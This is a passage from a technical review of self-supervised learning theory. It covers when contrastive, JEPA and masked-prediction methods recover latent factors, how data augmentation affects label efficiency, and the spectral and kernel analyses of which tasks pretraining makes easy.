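Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a similar result for a method without negative pairs. LeJEPA pulls the two views of an input together and prevents collapse by making the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof assumes that the latent factors are independent Gaussians and that each changes between views according to

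$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. A feature proportional to z has a correlation of ρ between the two views. The quadratic part of a feature has a correlation of only ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any bending of the features makes the views agree less, so the best encoder with one feature per factor is a rotation or reflection of the true factors.

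Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of processes they study, this exact linear recovery is possible only if the factors are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most stable feature of a single factor still preserves the order of that factor's values but may stretch some parts of their range more than others.

The result depends on all the factors changing at the same rate. Suppose one factor has ρ = 0.9, another has ρ = 0.5, and the features only have to be uncorrelated with equal variance. The square of the first factor has a correlation of 0.81, so it is a better second feature than the second factor. An encoder with two features would therefore learn the first factor and its square, and miss the second factor.

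### When augmentation leaves a factor unchanged

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, set the "Recovery Explanation" of contrastive learning against the "Invariance Explanation". Their objection to invariance is that it doesn't identify which factors are irrelevant, and a factor that is irrelevant to one task may decide another. They consider recovery the more complete explanation, but show that it needs what they call the diversity condition. For almost every starting point z and every region A of the latent space,

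$$\Pr(\tilde z\in A\mid z)=0\quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr(z\in A)=0.$$

The second view must be able to take any value that the data can take, so the condition fails if some factor never changes between views.

This requirement is strange for image classification. If the factors determine an image's class, augmentation must have some chance of turning a picture of a dog into one of a lorry, which engineers try to avoid. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues allows such changes to be extremely rare. With κ = 10, the point opposite z on the sphere is about 500 million times less likely than z itself, so training might never produce such a pair even though the condition holds.

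To see what happens when the condition fails, split the factors into a part u that stays fixed and a part v that changes, and consider an encoder that shrinks v slightly:

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\lambda v)\|},\qquad \lambda<1.$$

Two views of an image share u and differ only in v, so shrinking v makes them more similar. For example, suppose u has length 0.6, v has length 0.8, and v points in directions 60 degrees apart in the two views. Their similarity is 0.680 with λ = 1 and 0.705 with λ = 0.9. Shrinking v also spreads the features less evenly, which raises the loss. But because an even spread is optimal, a small departure from it raises the loss only in proportion to the square of its size, while the increase in similarity lowers the loss in proportion to the size itself. If the shrinkage is small enough, the second effect is larger, and the distorted encoder has a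 lower loss than any encoder that recovers the factors exactly.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested this with three factors on a sphere and five ways of generating data from them. They trained a general-purpose, fully connected network, first with all three factors varying between views and then with one fixed. They also trained encoders designed to invert each process. The table gives the R² for recovering the factors.

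| Process | All factors vary | One fixed | One fixed, inverting encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data are the factors themselves | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | No exact inverse available |
| Rotation in separate slices | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The spiral result varied widely between runs. The first row is the most striking because the network received the true factors as input and still scrambled them. With ten factors and a linear map, fixing just one factor was enough to reduce R² from 0.97 to 0.02.

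An encoder that ignored both changing factors and still spread its features evenly would have the lowest possible loss, about 5.71 for batches of 2,000. The network's loss was 5.71 in the first two rows of the table, so it must have based its features almost entirely on the one fixed factor and spread them over the whole sphere, perhaps like thread wound round a ball. Recovering that factor linearly would have given an R² of 0.33, so the network distorted even the factor it kept. The inverting encoders had almost perfect recovery but a higher loss, about 6.05.

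On this reading, the experiment supports the invariance account of what the loss rewards, and it also shows that invariance alone can produce badly arranged features. The inverting encoders show that a suitable architecture can fix the arrangement, but their designers knew the process that generated the data, and nobody knows that process for photographs.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also changed the loss so that every negative shares the fixed factor with the image it is compared with. The encoder can then no longer lower the loss by using that factor to tell images apart. The change raised R² to between 0.60 and 0.65 for four of the processes but lowered it slightly for the spiral. They prove that exact recovery minimises the new loss, but other solutions can minimise it too.

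### From synthetic factors to photographs

Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs, using the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, in which a ResNet-18 beat a vision transformer and a fully connected network. The networks had about 11 million parameters each and were compared under three sets of augmentations: all six types, cropping alone, and everything except cropping. All three architectures did best with the full set, although the fully connected network did almost as well with cropping alone. The ResNet's lead over the fully connected network was larger without cropping than with the full set.

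This agrees with their theory, but it doesn't test whether pretraining recovers the latent factors. Nobody knows those factors for CIFAR-10 photographs, so they measured linear-probe accuracy instead. None of the three sets is likely to satisfy the diversity condition either, since cropping and recolouring don't change one kind of object into another. Theories based on overlapping views and on blocking shortcuts also predict that richer augmentation helps.

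Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, come closer to testing whether recovery helps. They argue that real augmentations change every factor to some extent, but by very different amounts. A tiny crop alters some factors drastically, while blur changes sharpness moderately and hardly affects the class. They replace the usual similarity between two views with

$$-\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(x)-f_i(x^+)\big)^2,$$

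where training also sets the weights λ_i. A feature that changes a lot between views can then have a small weight, so the encoder doesn't have to discard it. Rusak and colleagues prove that the lowest loss recovers all the factors, up to rotations among those that change by the same amount.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new loss recovered more of the information that ordinary contrastive training discards, but linear probes became less accurate. If recovering the latent factors were the reason few labels are enough, better recovery should have improved classification, or at least not harmed it. This evidence is inconclusive because recovery on photographs has to be measured by proxies, such as how well the features predict which augmentation was applied. The probes also classified objects, a task for which much of the recovered information may be irrelevant, and a task that depended on colour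 or position might have benefited.

One compromise is to keep both fixed and changing factors but store them separately. *SplitJEPA* (2026) reports recovering them as two blocks of features in simulated systems and robot tasks. These experiments were small, and the paper describes scaling up to complex real scenes as the next step.

### Is geometry enough without augmentation?

In a toy example of two intersecting discs from Esser and colleagues, VICReg benefited from the unlabelled points and the older methods did not. This suggests that pretraining does more than unfold a structure already in the data. If that were all it did, a method that uses only the positions of the unlabelled points should do just as well. The discs are low-dimensional and each contains one class, so the weaker manifold assumption holds. But no empty gap separates the classes where the discs cross, so nearby points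 there can have different labels.

VICReg had extra information from augmented views. One version rotated each point within its own disc, which linked distant points of the same class and never linked the two classes. This version did about as well as kernel PCA with few unlabelled points and much better with many. However, the rotation requires knowing which disc each point belongs to, which is the label, and Esser and colleagues call this augmentation hypothetical. The other version, which blanked out random coordinates, is fairer evidence because it worked without using labels. The example didn't include a method based on a neighbourhood graph, which might have been a stronger geometric baseline.

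Shulei Wang (2025), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, analyses that rival directly. The data lie on several separate surfaces of dimension d, and each surface holds one subclass, such as red shirts or blue dresses. Let δ be the smallest distance between any two surfaces and n the number of unlabelled points. Wang proves that the features from a neighbourhood graph can separate the surfaces linearly if δ is much larger than

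$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

This is roughly the size of the largest holes that n random points leave on a surface. If the gap between two surfaces is smaller than these holes, it looks like another hole. Wang proves that when δ is well below this size, no method that uses only the points can reliably distinguish one surface from two.

Now suppose that d_s of the dimensions describe properties that augmentation leaves alone, and the rest describe properties that it changes, such as lighting. Augmenting an image shows every version of it under different lighting, so two images count as neighbours if any of their versions are close. To be linked, they only need to match in the d_s dimensions that augmentation doesn't change. The gap then only has to exceed

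$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d_s},$$

and Wang proves that this is also the best possible rate.

With a million points, d = 20 and d_s = 5, the two expressions are about 0.57 without augmentation and 0.11 with it, ignoring constants. Halving the smallest gap the method can detect takes roughly a million times as many points without augmentation, and about 32 times as many with it. For gaps between the two thresholds, Wang shows that the error of a linear classifier tends to zero with augmentation, while without it the classifier is in some cases no better than guessing.

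The theorem about labels requires at least one labelled example on each surface. Once that condition is met, the limit on the classifier's error depends on how closely the features match the ideal ones, and more labels barely change it. One label per class is therefore enough only if each class is a single surface. A class made up of 50 separate surfaces needs at least 50 labels.

The model also idealises augmentation. It assumes that each augmented view takes a fresh value of every changeable property from that property's full range, so a dim photograph is as likely to become bright as to stay dim. It also assumes that no augmentation moves an image to another surface. Real crops and colour changes don't fully meet either assumption.

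Wang tested the theory on MNIST by training the same convolutional encoder with and without augmentation, then fitting a linear classifier to tell whether a digit was below five. Augmentation and more unlabelled images both reduced the classifier's error, but raising the share of labels from 40% to 100% made little difference. The smallest labelled set had 12,000 images, so the experiment doesn't show that a few would be enough.

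Wang's theorem and the diversity condition lead to opposite advice about augmentation. Pretraining can recover all the latent factors only if augmentations can change every one of them, including whatever determines the class. But to separate classes that lie close together, augmentations must never change the class and must change as much else as possible. Ordinary photo augmentations follow the second rule. This may be why SimCLR's augmentations recovered under half of the variation in Zimmermann and colleagues' scenes but work so well for classifying objects.

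## Are hand-designed augmentations needed at all?

If pretraining saves labels because engineers choose augmentations that leave the class unchanged, an encoder trained without those choices should have much worse features.

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this with DINOv2, the 2023 successor to DINO. One part of its loss matches the features of different views of an image, and another predicts the features of masked patches. They compared four settings:

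- **Original:** random crops resized to a standard size, each with its own random changes such as colour shifts, blur and flipping.
- **Shared:** the same changes, but all views of an image get identical ones.
- **Crop and resize:** random crops resized to a standard size, with no other changes.
- **Crop:** crops of fixed size, with no random change of zoom or shape.

In the shared setting, if one view of a dog has a blue tint, the others do too, so the loss does not train the encoder to ignore the tint. The network still trains on more varied images, because different images get different tints. Comparing the original and shared settings therefore measures the effect of enforcing invariance, while comparing the shared setting with plain cropping and resizing measures the effect of variety.

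### Variety without enforced invariance

Enforcing invariance made little difference. For a large vision transformer, switching from original to shared augmentations lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The drop was 1.0 points with ImageNet-22k (about 14 million images) and 0.4 points with a set of 142 million. Removing the extra changes altogether lowered accuracy considerably more than sharing them did when the pretraining set was small, but not when it was large. The table gives linear-probe accuracies after pretraining on 142 million images, with and without the masked-patch part of the loss.

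| Setting | ImageNet, with masking | ImageNet, no masking | Species, with masking | Species, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop and resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by increasing the amount and variety of training data, and that enforced invariance is secondary. Two other results fit this. Without the extra changes, training for longer on 1.3 million images made the features worse, probably through overfitting. Leaving the changes out also lowered scores more for larger networks, from 0.6 points for the two smallest to 1.5 for the largest.

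The table only partly supports the conclusion. Without masking, enforced invariance added 1.4 points on ImageNet, and the extra variety added nothing. For identifying species, enforced invariance added 0.6 points and variety added 2.8. Which matters more seems to depend on the task, although some of these differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

The shared setting also removed less invariance than its design suggests. Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 augmented versions of each of 100 images and measured how similar their features were. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the original setting, 0.64 for shared and 0.56 for cropping alone. An encoder can evidently become fairly insensitive to colour and blur without being directly trained for it, so the experiment doesn't show that invariance itself is unimportant.

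The comparison also doesn't measure how many labels each encoder needs, because the classifiers trained on full labelled sets, which for ImageNet means about 1,300 examples per class. A classifier can learn from that many examples that colour is irrelevant to a dog's breed, but it might not learn this from five. The invariance account is meant to explain how pretraining saves those extra examples. DINO and MAE, for example, performed equally well after fine-tuning on every ImageNet label but very differently with frozen features and one label per class.

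On tasks outside DINOv2's usual benchmarks, fewer augmentations often helped. After pretraining on ImageNet-22k, the crop encoder recognised traffic signs with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the original. Although colour matters for signs, the benefit must have come from leaving out the random changes of zoom and shape, because the crop-and-resize encoder also trained without colour changes and scored only 76.3%. On company logos, the original did better, with 80.1% compared with 76.9% for the crop encoder.

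### What cropping still supplies

Even the crop setting produces different views of each image. It resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels, then takes large crops 224 pixels across and small ones 98 pixels across, which cover about 77% and 15% of the image. A small crop may contain little more than a car's wheel, and the loss pulls its features towards those of the nearly complete car. The chains in overlap theory can therefore still form.

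That theory also gives a reason why more data could replace colour changes. If no augmentation can turn a red car blue, red and blue cars are harder to link directly, but a larger dataset is more likely to include cars with colours in between. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that pretraining needs hand-picked invariances to colour and blur, but not against learning from two views of the same image.

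Moutakanni and colleagues argue that cropping and masking, unlike colour changes, carry over to almost any kind of data. However, *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* points out that cropping a tumour out of a brain scan can change what the scan means. Cropping works well on everyday photographs partly because the photographer has usually put one object near the centre, so most crops show some of it.

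Lao (2026), in *Position*, counts such choices as human supervision, even when nobody has labelled the images. A web search for tigers returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and a search for cups returns many with the handle on the right. Lao also finds that the ImageNet accuracy of DINO-type encoders rises with the amount of training data when the images centre on objects, but drops when training moves to more generic images. DINOv2's developers built the set of 142 million images used by Moutakanni and colleagues by selecting web images that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet. Some of the knowledge that engineers used to put into augmentations may now enter through the choice of images.

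Hand-designed augmentations still help with smaller datasets. Moummad et al. (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species, about 50 per species. SimCLR did poorly compared with supervised training when it used only crops and flips, but nearly matched it with augmentations adapted to plants. DINOv2 did well with crops alone on far larger datasets, but its method and network are also different, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the different results.

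### How much progress came from augmentations?

Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024), in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Moutakanni and colleagues. They trained six methods on ImageNet with increasingly varied augmentations and measured linear-probe accuracy:

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
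| Crops only | 43.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 21.4% | 49.8% | 65.1% |
| SimCLR's set | 68.7% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 74.2% |
| Multi-crop | 71.2% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 78.0% | 75.9% |

Multi-crop adds several small crops of each image to the usual two views. Morningstar and colleagues estimate that better augmentations account for about 5 points of DINO's improvement over SimCLR, larger networks for 2.3 and changes to the algorithm for 2.1. Most of the gain from the algorithm came from using a slowly moving average of the network as a teacher. When they matched these ingredients, all the ResNet-based methods performed about equally well, so the choice of loss hardly mattered.

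The 5-point figure depends heavily on DINO, which gained 15.6 points of accuracy going from SimCLR's augmentations to multi-crop. The other five methods gained only 2.8 points on average, and for them augmentations mattered only slightly more than the algorithm. Part of the improvement also comes from multi-crop's extra small crops, which Moutakanni and colleagues kept in all their settings.

The remaining disagreement is about the first row. DINO scored 49.8% with crops alone in this study, whereas DINOv2 reached 78.7% with cropping and resizing after pretraining on the same 1.3 million images. DINOv2 used a larger network and masked prediction, but tuning may explain most of the gap. Morningstar and colleagues kept the training settings that each method's developers had chosen when using strong augmentations. When Moutakanni and colleagues ran DINOv2 on ImageNet with settings meant for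 longer training on larger datasets, cropping and resizing gave only 49.6%. Changing the learning rate alone raised this to 74.2%, and changing the other settings too raised it to 78.7%. Earlier work may therefore have overstated the need for strong augmentations because its training settings were not tuned for weaker ones.

### Why predicting a hidden part can save labels

Masked prediction does not require colour changes or blur, and it can still reduce the number of labelled examples needed, as it did in the brain-scan experiments by Ergün and colleagues.

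Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, give a reason why this could work. They split each input into a visible part X₁ and a hidden part X₂, and train an encoder ψ to predict the hidden part with the lowest squared error. The best possible prediction is the average hidden part, given what is visible. Their main assumption is that the two parts are independent once the class y is known. The visible part then helps with the prediction only by indicating the class, so

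$$\psi(x_1)=E[X_2\mid x_1]=\sum_y P(y\mid x_1)\,E[X_2\mid y].$$

Suppose the classes are desert, forest and sea, and the task is to predict the average colour of a hidden patch. The mean red, green and blue values are (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) for desert, (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for forest and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for sea. If the visible part makes sea 70% likely and forest 30%, the best prediction is (0.13, 0.36, 0.55). No other mixture of the three mean colours gives this result, so a linear function of the predicted colour recovers the class probabilities, even though the task doesn't involve predicting the class.

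This requires the mean hidden parts of the k classes to be linearly independent. If two classes had the same mean colour, the prediction would not distinguish them. Lee and colleagues prove that, when this condition holds, fitting a linear function to n labelled examples adds a squared error of roughly σ²k/n, where σ² measures the noise in the labels. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to the number of classes, or a fixed number per class. For a linear model on D raw features, pretraining reduces the requirement from about D labels to about k, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the visible part always determines the class, one label per class is enough, because every desert then gets exactly the same features.

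Full independence is as unrealistic here as it was for the positive pairs of Arora and colleagues, since both parts of a red car tend to be red. Lee and colleagues allow for this by adding an unobserved variable, such as the car's colour, so that the parts are independent given both the class and that variable. If the variable has h possible values, the number of labels needed grows to about kh, or h times as many per class. The hidden part must also have at least kh dimensions and differ suitably between all combinations of class and variable. For ten classes with 20 variants each, 200 labels are needed instead of 10, up to the same constants.

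The parts need only be approximately independent, but any remaining dependence adds an error that more labels can't remove, as does imperfect pretraining. Both errors are larger when the hidden part is only weakly related to the class, which makes it hard to choose what to hide. A patch next to the visible region may be easy to fill in by continuing its texture, while a distant patch may be independent of the visible region but contain little information about the object.

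The assumptions are easier to meet in a topic model of text, where each document mixes k topics. The model generates each word by picking a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic, so the two halves of a document are independent given the mixture. There are infinitely many possible mixtures, but Lee and colleagues show that a task depending linearly on the mixture needs only about k labels. The model ignores the grammar and word order of real sentences.

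In simulations with Gaussian classes, the error rose in proportion to both the number of classes and the measured dependence between the parts, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues also tested American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. They hid the central square containing the face, trained a network to fill it in from the surrounding border, and fitted a linear model on the frozen features to predict the year. This method was more accurate than a linear model or a ResNet-18 trained directly on the border. The experiment supports the idea that predicting a hidden part is useful, but it didn't test whether face and border are nearly independent given the year, so the theory's explanation could still be wrong for these photographs.

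### Predicting features or reconstructing pixels

If masked prediction can put the class into the features, MAE's poor accuracy with one label per class needs an explanation. *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests one by comparing two linear encoders. The first matches the features of two views, with a constraint that prevents collapse. The second reconstructs the original input from an augmented view. The data contain features that the later task needs and irrelevant ones, such as background details.

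Their conditions are easiest to see with one feature of each kind and an encoder that can keep only one. Let the important feature have variance s and the irrelevant one variance g. Augmentation adds noise of variance t to the important feature and α²g to the irrelevant one, so a larger α means that augmentation disturbs the irrelevant feature more. The encoder keeps whichever feature has the higher score:

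| Training method | Score of important feature | Score of irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Matching features | s/(s + t) | 1/(1 + α²) |
| Reconstructing inputs | s²/(s + t) | g/(1 + α²) |

The scores in the first row are correlations between a feature's values in two augmented views, so they depend on how large the feature is relative to the added noise, not on its size alone. Those in the second row measure how much of the reconstruction error the encoder removes by keeping the feature, so large features have an advantage. Matching features keeps the important one if α² > t/s, while reconstruction requires

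$$\alpha^2>\frac{g(s+t)}{s^2}-1.$$

When s = 1 and t = 0.25, a strong irrelevant feature with g = 9 means that matching features needs α² above 0.25 and reconstruction needs it above 10.25. If the irrelevant feature is weak, with g = 0.25, matching has the same requirement, but reconstruction works without augmenting that feature at all. In this simple case, reconstruction has the easier condition exactly when g is less than s. With several features, the comparison instead uses a threshold that depends on the weakest important ones.

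More unlabelled data doesn't remove either requirement. With enough labelled examples, a supervised model can learn to ignore irrelevant features whatever the augmentation, because the same label appears with many different backgrounds. A self-supervised model can learn which features are irrelevant only from the augmentation. Cropping changes the background and position, which may be the most important features to ignore in photographs. This could explain why DINOv2 succeeds without colour changes.

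Experiments with linear models on handwritten digits with added noise agreed with the theory. Van Assel and colleagues then compared deep encoders on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images corrupted by pixelation, random noise or zoom blur. Relative to its value at the mildest corruption level, linear-probe accuracy at the most severe level was lower by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. With pixelation, MAE's accuracy dropped from 64.9% to 46.8%, and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%.

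This fits the prediction that strong irrelevant variation hurts reconstruction more, but it is a loose test. Blur and pixelation also destroy detail that the classifier needs, whereas the irrelevant features in the theory leave the important ones intact. The theory may also explain MAE's low accuracy with one label. Much of an image's pixel content has little to do with the object's class, and an encoder that has to reconstruct all of it may give the class only a small share of its features' variation. Fine-tuning on many labels could correct this, which would explain why MAE and DINO ended up performing about equally well.

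I-JEPA and the masked part of DINOv2's loss combine the two approaches by predicting the features of hidden patches rather than their pixels. In experiments by Moutakanni and colleagues, this part of the loss raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points when cropping was the only augmentation, but by only 0.4 with the original augmentations. Masked prediction may therefore partly make up for the missing augmentations.

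### Working backwards from the features

Most theories start with the augmentations and work out what features they produce. *A Theoretical Characterization* instead starts with the desired features and works out which augmentation would produce them. It proves that a single augmentation is enough for VICReg and the spectral contrastive loss. This augmentation leaves the input unchanged half the time and otherwise removes everything that the desired features don't depend on.

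For example, suppose each input is three numbers and the desired feature is the first. The augmentation sets the other two to zero. The first number stays the same in every view, while any linear feature that uses the others changes, so the best encoder with one feature keeps only the first number. For more complicated features, a kernel's fixed nonlinear map first turns each input into a much longer vector, and the construction then does the same thing to that vector. The resulting features match the desired ones up to an invertible linear map and a shift, which a linear classifier can undo.

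Good augmentations don't need to be varied or produce realistic images. In one experiment, researchers used the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 as the target and computed the matching augmentations for handwritten digits. The augmented images didn't look like the original digits, but training on them reproduced the target closely. With VICReg on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the ResNet-50 target was 0.14, compared with 120 for random features.

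The proof covers kernel models and the solution with the smallest parameters, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary neural network would find the same features. It also holds for any target, including one that is useless for recognising objects. Constructing a useful augmentation required an encoder that already had useful features.

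## Can one theory predict which tasks become easy?

The augmentation graph, Laplacian eigenmaps and VICReg all favour features that change as little as possible between related inputs. Spectral theory generalises this with a single operator (a rule that turns one function into another) that describes how augmentation links inputs and determines which features the best encoder keeps. Whether a task needs few labels then depends on how well those features match its labels.

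### The functions that change least between views

Take any function f that assigns a number to a view, such as its average brightness. The two-view operator T replaces the value of f at a view x with the average value of f on another view of the same image:

$$(Tf)(x)=E[f(X_2)\mid X_1=x].$$

If f measures brightness and augmentation sets each view's brightness independently at random, one view's brightness doesn't help predict another's, so Tf is constant. If f is 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and every view clearly shows whether the image is of a dog, Tf equals f.

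An eigenfunction ψ is a function that T only rescales, so that Tψ = λψ. The eigenvalue λ lies between 0 and 1 because the two views are independent draws from the same image. If ψ has mean 0 and variance 1, λ is the correlation between its values on two views. It follows, as Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, point out, that

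$$E\big[(\psi(X_1)-\psi(X_2))^2\big]=1+1-2\lambda=2-2\lambda.$$

A function with an eigenvalue near 1 barely changes between two views of the same input, while one with an eigenvalue of 0 takes unrelated values on them. The leading eigenfunctions are therefore the functions that change least between views, given that each must be uncorrelated with the ones before it.

The four-view graph is the smallest useful case. A function on this graph is a list of four numbers, and T is the table of probabilities for the second view given the first. T's eigenvalues are 1 minus those of the Laplacian. With the same numbers as before, the class function has λ = 0.8 and the two differences within classes each have λ = 0.3. As a check, the class function switches between 1 and −1 in 10% of positive pairs, and each switch is a squared change of 4, so the average squared change is 0.4, which equals 2 − 2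 × 0.8.

### Why training selects them

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, a September 2026 paper by Luthra, Bryant, Zhu and Galanti, studies an idealised training objective. An encoder F with r features maximises

$$E\big[F(X_1)\cdot F(X_2)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[F(X)]=0,\quad E[F(X)F(X)^\top]=I.$$

The second constraint, called whitening, makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Without it, the encoder could copy the most stable function into every feature.

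To prove this, we can write each feature as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, f = Σ a_jψ_j, with squared weights that add up to 1. Its agreement between views is then Σ λ_j a_j². Because the r features are uncorrelated, their squared weights on any one eigenfunction add up to at most 1, and their squared weights on all eigenfunctions add up to r. Total agreement is therefore largest when the squared weights on each of the first r eigenfunctions add up to 1, so the best encoder's features are those eigenfunctions, up to a rotation.

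This requires a gap between the eigenvalues λ_r and λ_{r+1}. In the four-view graph, an encoder with one feature keeps the class. A second feature could be either of the two differences, or a mixture of them, because their eigenvalues are equal.

Similar results hold for other losses. Luthra and colleagues show that a covariance penalty like VICReg's selects the same functions but stretches the more stable ones. A simplified objective that predicts one view's features from the other's, as BYOL and I-JEPA do, does the same, although the proof leaves out the slowly updated teacher networks that those methods use. For contrastive learning, Johnson and colleagues show that SimCLR's loss and the spectral loss are both lowest when the similarity assigned to two views is proportional to how many times more often they form a positive pair than they would by chance. The leading eigenfunctions can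 then be extracted from those similarities. On two artificial datasets where the correct similarities were known, networks recovered the eigenfunctions approximately. Their accuracy depended on the augmentation strength and on how the network computed similarity.

### Links to older methods

Balestriero and LeCun (2022) connected these losses to established statistical methods in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*. They start from a fixed set of views and a matrix G that marks the positive pairs. If VICReg's variance and covariance terms are exactly zero, minimising the rest of its loss is the same as Laplacian eigenmaps, Belkin and Niyogi's method for unfolding curved data, with the positive pairs as the graph's edges. Barlow Twins corresponds to canonical correlation analysis, which finds maximally correlated features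 of two sets of measurements. A simplified SimCLR resembles ISOMAP, which is designed to preserve distances between points.

They prove that a linear classifier can fit a task perfectly on the resulting features exactly when the task's labels are a combination of the eigenvectors of G with non-zero eigenvalues. This condition can be too easy to meet, because every labelling of the photographs satisfies it when different photographs share no views.

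For positive pairs that don't suit the task, Balestriero and LeCun recommend VICReg with a low weight on invariance, because it can keep directions that G doesn't encode, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins discard them.

### Separating the augmentation from the network

Saunshi and colleagues argued that guarantees ignoring the network's architecture are useless when different images share no views. In *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2024) responded with an error bound that holds for an encoder of any architecture and size.

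They assume that the function to be learned is an average over views, f(x) = E[g(A) | x], where A is a random view of x. All such functions form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which has its own measure of a function's size. If f = Σ u_jψ_j, where the ψ_j are now the most stable functions of the original image, its squared size is

$$\sum_j \frac{u_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 adds 1.1 times its squared weight to the function's size, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds ten times. A classifier restricted to functions of limited size must therefore rely mainly on stable components.

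The bound has two parts. The first grows with τ², which measures how far the encoder's d features fall short of the most stable functions and can never be less than λ_{d+1}. The second part is at most proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}},$$

where n is the number of labels. The augmentation complexity κ measures how strongly a view identifies the image it came from. It equals 1 if a view carries no information about its source. For N equally common images with disjoint views, κ² equals N.

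The architecture still matters, because training determines τ and training depends on the network. With disjoint views, the first N eigenvalues all equal 1, so τ² is at least 1 for any encoder with fewer than N features. The theorem requires τ to be below 1, so it gives no guarantee in the case that concerned Saunshi and colleagues. When views overlap, researchers can use the bound to study the augmentation through κ and the quality of the encoder through τ.

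The value of κ can be very large. Suppose an input is a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and augmentation hides each number with probability one half. Then κ² = 1.5^50, or about 640 million. Hiding a continuous block of half the numbers reduces κ² to at most 34 million, so the pattern of masking matters as well as the amount. Neither value gives a useful guarantee for a few labels. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that real data avoid this problem because they vary in fewer directions.

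They also pretrained language models with different shares of the words masked, then fine-tuned them. The best share was 15% for judging whether a sentence answers a question and 40% for judging the sentiment of film reviews. With less masking, the models did much better on training examples than on new ones, and with too much they fit the training examples poorly. This supports a trade-off in augmentation strength, but fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the result doesn't isolate what pretraining contributed.

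### From augmentation to any kind of context

*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory beyond pairs of views. It pairs each input with a context variable, such as an augmented copy, a class label, a neighbouring data point or the output of another network. Its operator averages a function of the context over all the contexts that can accompany a given input. When the context is a view, the operator's leading functions are again the most stable functions. When the context is a label and the classes have equal sizes, the leading functions span the same space as the collapsed features of a supervised network.

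When the network instead reconstructs the original input from a corrupted copy, the operator gains an extra factor that favours functions accounting for much of the variation in the pixels. This agrees with Van Assel and colleagues' finding that reconstruction favours strong features, whether or not a task needs them. A theory based only on stability between views would not fully describe MAE.

An encoder that keeps the most stable functions is also the safest choice for an unknown task. Suppose the average eigenvalue of the functions that make up a task, weighted by each function's share of the task, is 0.9. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the first function the encoder leaves out has an eigenvalue of 0.5, the encoder misses at most 20% of the task, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Zhai and colleagues prove that no other encoder with the same number of features has a better worst case,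 provided the average eigenvalue is high enough.

One experiment tested whether networks find these functions, using measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish. Each animal's context was one of its 30 nearest neighbours in the data. The experiment trained networks with VICReg and compared their 128 features with the exact eigenfunctions. The best networks reached a canonical correlation score of about 0.9, where 1 means that the two sets contain the same information. Increasing network size raised the score at first but later lowered it, probably because larger networks were harder to train. This is direct evidence that training can find the predicted functions, but it comes from a small table with eight measurements per animal.

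Zhai and colleagues then tried to predict how useful a context would be with a score computed from its eigenvalues alone, without knowing the task. They tested 140 contexts on each of 28 tabular datasets. The median correlation between the score and the actual error was 0.59, but on one dataset it was −0.35. The features in this test were the exact eigenfunctions, so poor training cannot explain the failures.

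The eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict which tasks become easy, because that also depends on which eigenfunctions the target lies on. On the abalone data, the first five eigenfunctions accounted for most of the variation in the target that all the eigenfunctions together captured, and the context that kept few functions stable worked best. When the task was to say whether a handwritten digit was above four, the relevant information was spread over at least 150 functions, and the context that kept many stable worked best.

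### How much of a task the encoder keeps

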